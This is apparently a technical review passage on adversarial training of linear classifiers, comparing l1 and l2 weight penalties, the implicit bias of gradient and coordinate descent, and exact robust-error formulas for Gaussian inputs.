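Here, a vector is dense if every entry is +1 or −1, and k-sparse if k entries are +1 or −1 and the rest are zero. The table gives the two bounds for d = 10,000 and k = 10, with the last term dropped and the rest multiplied by √n. Each cell lists the ℓ1 bound first and the ℓ2 bound second.

| True weights w* | Inputs | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | 89,000 / 20,000 | 90,000 / 21,000 | 94,000 / 25,000 |
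| 10-sparse | dense | 89 / 632 | 90 / 664 | 94 / 791 |
| dense | 10-sparse | 89,000 / 632 | 90,000 / 1,632 | 94,000 / 5,632 |
| 10-sparse | 10-sparse | 89 / 20 | 90 / 52 | 94 / 178 |

When the target w* and the inputs are both dense, the bounds for limiting the ℓ₁ norm and the ℓ₂ norm have the same order apart from a logarithmic factor. The attack adds εd to each bound, because ‖w*‖₁ and √d‖w*‖₂ both equal d. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore expect the two limits to perform about equally under a strong attack.

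ℓ1 is the better norm to penalize when w* is sparse and the inputs are dense. The ℓ2 bound is 7.1 times as large without an attack and 8.4 times as large at ε = 0.5, so most of the advantage is present even without an attack. Suppose that every input agrees with w* on all ten relevant coordinates. At ε = 0.1 the worst-case margin of w* is 9, so we can divide w* and both bounds by 9. Reducing the complexity terms to 0.1 then takes about 10,000 examples with the ℓ1 bound and 544,000 with the ℓ2 bound.

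Without an attack, a dense w* with sparse inputs favours ℓ2 by a factor of 141. But the values for ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 in this row describe data that cannot exist. The margin of w* is at most 10, because the input has only ten nonzero entries, and the attack reduces that margin by 10,000ε. So w* can withstand the attack only if ε is below 0.001, and at that radius the attack only raises the ℓ2 bound from 632 to 642.

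A similar limit applies whenever w* is dense. For w* to classify correctly under attack, ε‖w*‖₁ must be smaller than the clean margin, which is at most B‖w*‖₂. If all entries of w* have the same size, then ε√d is below B, so the attack increases the ℓ2 bound by less than half. This explains why, as Tsilivis and colleagues note, the dimension-dependent term matters in the ℓ2 bound only when w* is sparse.

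The last row is the paper's main example of a disadvantage caused by the attack. The ℓ2 bound is lower than the ℓ1 bound when ε is below 0.23 and higher when ε is above it. If all inputs have the same ten nonzero coordinates, the logarithm in the ℓ1 bound counts only those ten, and the bounds cross at ε = 0.09 instead.

### Comparing upper bounds

A smaller upper bound is a better guarantee, but the error may still be smaller under the other norm limit, because both bounds cover every classifier with norm up to ‖w*‖p, while training picks one with the largest possible worst-case margin. The matching lower bound of Awasthi and colleagues also concerns the complexity of the whole class, so it doesn't show which limit gives the smaller error.

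The last row of the table shows how misleading the comparison can be. If the same ten coordinates are nonzero in every input, the other 9,990 are always zero, like the pixels in a black border around an image. The ℓ2 classifier with the largest worst-case margin puts no weight on those 9,990 coordinates, so its error does not depend on d.

In the table's notation, the ramp-loss bound with the capped attack replaces ε√d by B whenever ε√d is larger, so the ℓ2 bound never exceeds 3B‖w*‖₂ = 30. This is below even the improved ℓ1 bound, which is 49 without an attack and rises with ε. The advantage of ℓ1 in the last row therefore comes from the dimension factor in R_adv, which a bound on the loss can avoid. The cap makes no difference in the second row, so the bounds still favor ℓ1 when w* is sparse and the inputs are dense.

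### How the training algorithm chooses the norm

Without an explicit penalty, the norm of the trained weights depends on the algorithm. On separable data, gradient descent tends to find weights with a small ℓ2 norm, and coordinate descent tends to find weights with a small ℓ1 norm. Tsilivis and colleagues treat both as steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given ℓp length, with p = 2 for gradient descent and p = 1 for coordinate descent.

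Their proof is for the exponential loss, e^(−m) at margin m, and very small steps. Let γ be the largest worst-case margin that weights of ℓp norm 1 can achieve on the whole training set. Moving w in the direction of those weights raises every worst-case margin at a rate of at least γ, so the total loss L falls at a rate of at least γL. Steepest descent lowers the loss at least as fast, so ln(1/L) rises by at least γ for each unit of ℓp distance travelled. The smallest worst-case margin is at least ln(1/L), because L is at least its largest term. Starting from zero, the distance travelled is at least ‖w‖p, so the smallest worst-case margin divided by ‖w‖p approaches γ, the highest possible value.

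The algorithms differ under an ℓ∞ attack when the only training example is x = (1, 0.5) with y = +1. Gradient descent approaches the direction (1 − ε, 0.5 − ε), with any negative entry replaced by zero. This direction is (1, 0.5) without an attack, (0.75, 0.25) at ε = 0.25, and (1, 0) from ε = 0.5 onwards. Coordinate descent approaches (1, 0) at every ε.

In general, an ℓ∞ attack does not change the classifier that coordinate descent favours, as long as some classifier still fits the attacked data. Dividing the worst-case margin by ‖w‖₁ gives

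y(w·x)/‖w‖₁ − ε,

and subtracting ε from every example leaves the best direction the same. For gradient descent, the attack acts like an extra ℓ1 penalty that grows with ε. Let ε* be the largest radius at which some linear classifier still fits the attacked sample. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that at ε* every choice of p leads to the same set of solutions.

Changing how the model represents its weights can have a similar effect to changing the algorithm. A diagonal linear network writes each weight as wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ² and trains a and b by gradient descent. It can represent exactly the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model, but gradient descent now tends towards solutions with a small sum of all the aⱼ² and bⱼ². For a given wⱼ, aⱼ² + bⱼ² is smallest when aⱼ or bⱼ is zero, and it then equals |wⱼ|, so the smallest possible sum is ‖w‖₁. The underlying theorem guarantees only that training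 approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a minimum. Tsilivis and colleagues believe that the limit is the true minimum but do not prove it.

### Simulations with 512 coordinates

Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent, coordinate descent and diagonal networks on artificial data with d = 512 and n from 64 to 1,024. In the dense setting, they drew both the inputs and w* from a standard normal distribution and labelled each input by the sign of w*·x. In the sparse setting, w* had about four nonzero entries. They computed ε* for each training set and ran most comparisons at a quarter of that radius. Robust training accuracy reached 100% in nearly every run, so the robust gap was essentially the error rate on attacked test data.

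- With dense w* and dense inputs, the algorithms had similar gaps without an attack. Under attack, the robust gap of gradient descent was more than 20 percentage points larger than that of the other two when training examples were few.
- With sparse w* and dense inputs, coordinate descent and diagonal networks were already better without an attack, and their lead grew under attack.
- With dense w* and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent did not do better than gradient descent, even under attack.

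Tsilivis and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds fail to predict the first result. In the table above, the ℓ2 bound for two dense vectors is about a quarter of the ℓ1 bound. A likely reason for the mismatch is that coordinate descent uses few weights. Maximizing the smallest margin for a given ℓ1 norm has a solution with at most n nonzero weights, so with 64 examples, ‖w‖₁ is at most √64 = 8 times ‖w‖₂. Gradient descent without an attack spreads the weight over all 512 coordinates, and the ratio is about 18. Relative to the classifier's ℓ2 norm, an attack of the same radius then removes more than twice as much margin. Bounds based on the norm of w* don't account for how sparse the trained weights are.

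Coordinate descent's advantage was largest at moderate attack strengths. It grew between ε = 0 and ε*/4 and shrank as ε approached ε*, where the solutions coincide. Coordinate descent could also be less accurate on clean inputs. With dense data and training at ε*/2, its average gap was larger than gradient descent's on clean inputs, though smaller under attack.

These data do not satisfy the assumption behind Proposition 3.2. A normally distributed input can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary of w*, so even w* misclassifies some inputs under attack. When w* is dense, an attack of radius 0.01 causes it to misclassify about 14% of inputs. The appendix also mislabels some of its recipes for sparse data, and none of the recipes makes both w* and the inputs sparse. The results for dense data are therefore the easiest to interpret. Tsilivis and colleagues extend the comparison to neural networks,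 where the choice of algorithm also affected robust accuracy.

### Large steps and slow convergence

Practical training uses much larger steps than these proofs allow. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that under an ℓ∞ attack, gradient descent on the logistic loss with any constant step size still approaches the direction with the largest worst-case margin for a given ℓ2 norm. An earlier proof, which they credit to Li and colleagues, needed steps that shrink exponentially with √d.

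The distance from the limiting direction after t steps is of order

ln ln t / ln t,

and Feng and Paudice give a data set with two examples on which it falls no faster. If their limit formula is already accurate after a million steps, the distance there is 0.19, an angle of about 11 degrees. After a trillion steps it is 0.12. Tsilivis and colleagues stopped training once the loss reached 0.001, so their classifiers may still have been some way from the limits in the theorem.

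High dimension can also slow down training. For any ε below 2 and any large enough number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a single training example on which the attacked loss, after T steps with any fixed step size, is still above a positive constant that depends only on ε. The example has one coordinate equal to 2 and 16T⁴ coordinates equal to 1/(4T²). The best weight on each small coordinate is zero, because the attacker can reverse the coordinate's sign. But gradient descent keeps overshooting zero, and each nonzero weight lets the attacker reduce the margin. Together, these reductions outweigh the margin gained from the large coordinate.

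The construction is extreme because it needs 16 trillion coordinates for T = 1,000. If some linear classifier fits a fixed data set under attack, the loss on that data set still tends to zero at a rate of about 1/t.

### Exact errors for Gaussian inputs

Vilucchio and colleagues compute the error itself rather than an upper bound on it. In their main model, the inputs have independent standard normal coordinates, and the entries of w* are drawn independently from a single distribution. Training minimizes the total attacked loss plus λ‖w‖p^p, and n and d grow together with n/d fixed. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2025) had analysed adversarial training in the same kind of limit with an ℓ2 penalty, and the newer paper allows other penalties.

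The error under attack depends on the trained weights through only two numbers. One is the angle θ between w and w*. The other is

A = ε‖w‖r* / ‖w‖₂,

the margin that the attack removes, measured in standard deviations of the output w·x. If the labels contain no noise, the error rate under attack is

θ/π + 2 ∫₀^A Φ(t cot θ) φ(t) dt,

where φ and Φ are the density and the distribution function of a standard normal variable. The first term is the clean error. The second is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly until the attacker moves them.

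For example, two classifiers at an angle of 60 degrees to w* each have a clean error of 33.3%. If A is 0.16 for the first, its boundary error is 6.6% and its total error is 39.9%. If the second has the same ℓ2 norm but a tenth of the ℓ1 norm, an ℓ∞ attack of the same radius gives A = 0.016 and a total error of 34.0%.

This formula holds for any fixed w in any dimension. Predicting θ and A for trained weights is hard. Vilucchio and colleagues reduce the problem to eight equations in eight unknowns, which they solve numerically. Simulations with d = 1,000 agree with the predictions.

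For an ℓ∞ attack, ε has to shrink as d grows. If the trained weights are roughly Gaussian, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8√d times ‖w‖₂, so A would grow without limit at a fixed ε. Different versions of the paper print the scaling differently, but the worst-case margin in the derivation has a finite limit only if

ε = ε₀/√d

with ε₀ fixed. With d = 1,000 and ε₀ = 0.2, the attacker can move each coordinate by 0.0063. As noted earlier, this scaling cancels the dimension factor for p = 2. The exact results can therefore show which penalty works best, but they cannot test whether an attack of fixed radius becomes more harmful as d grows.

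### The best penalty as the attack grows

With λ tuned separately for each penalty, the ℓ1 penalty gives a lower robust error than ℓ2 when the attack is strong and examples are few, and a higher one when the attack is weak and examples are more plentiful. Vilucchio and colleagues map the difference in robust error for n/d between 0.1 and 1 and ε₀ up to 0.5 in the published version of their paper (2026). The map's scale runs from −0.04 to 0.10, so switching from ℓ2 to ℓ1 lowers the robust error by up to about 10 percentage points in some places and raises it by up to about 4 in others.

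When n/d is very small, the advantage of ℓ1 comes entirely from the boundary error, which tends to zero for p = 1 but not for p = 2 or p = 3. Vilucchio and colleagues find this pattern numerically, and counting nonzero weights explains it. Among all weights that produce the same n outputs on the training inputs, some vector with the smallest ℓ1 norm has at most n nonzero entries. Hence ‖w‖₁ ≤ √n‖w‖₂, and

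A ≤ ε₀√(n/d).

For ε₀ = 0.2 and n/d = 0.01, this is 0.02, compared with about 0.16 for weights spread over all coordinates. The boundary error is then at most about 1% for ℓ1 and about 6% for the spread-out weights. But neither classifier is useful with so little data, because the clean error is close to 50%.

With as many examples as coordinates, the best exponent p moves smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack strength ε₀ increases. Under other attack norms, the best p also moves towards the dual exponent. For example, it approaches 3 under a strong ℓ3/2 attack.

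Vilucchio and colleagues also test an ellipsoidal attack that can move half of the coordinates further than the other half. As the Rademacher bounds suggested, the dual-norm penalty, A = Σ⁻¹, gives the lowest robust error of the three penalties tested, and its advantage grows with ε. But the robust errors in their plot range from roughly 45% to 60%, so these classifiers too perform poorly under attack.

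The exact results therefore support the general advice from the Rademacher bounds to move towards the dual norm as the attack gets stronger. But keeping p at or below r* is not always best, since p = 2 can be the best choice against a weak ℓ∞ attack.

The bounds also don't explain why the ℓ1 penalty helps when w* is dense, because the attack then adds the same amount to the ℓ1 and ℓ2 bounds. The exact errors differ because the penalties produce trained weights with different θ and A.

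The bounds are also much larger than the error in this setting. For ‖w‖₂ = 1, the outputs have standard deviation 1 and the inputs have ℓ2 norm about √d. With ρ = 0.5, the standard part of the margin bound is 4√(d/n), which is 4 when n = d. Reducing it to 0.1 would require 1,600 examples per coordinate. In the exact calculations for n = d, the robust error is mostly between about 25% and 45%, depending on the attack and the penalty.

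### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

An ordinary attack may move an input across the boundary of w*, so that the true label changes too. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, exclude such attacks by requiring the perturbation to leave w*·x unchanged. The attacker can then remove

ε · min over ν of ‖w − νw*‖r*

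from the margin. This is never more than ε‖w‖r*, and it is zero if w is a multiple of w*. If the labels contain no noise, the attack has exactly the effect of an ordinary attack with a smaller radius.

They recommend penalizing the dual norm here too, because it is an upper bound on this distance. For a dense w*, though, reducing that bound can increase the distance. Suppose every entry of w* is 1 and r = ∞. A classifier proportional to w* has the largest possible ℓ1 norm for its ℓ2 norm, but a consistent attack does not reduce its margin. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has the smallest possible ℓ1 norm for its ℓ2 norm, but a consistent attack reduces its margin by the full ε‖w‖₁. An ℓ1 penalty that pushes the weights from the first classifier towards the second reduces the margin that an ordinary attack can remove, but makes consistent attacks more effective.
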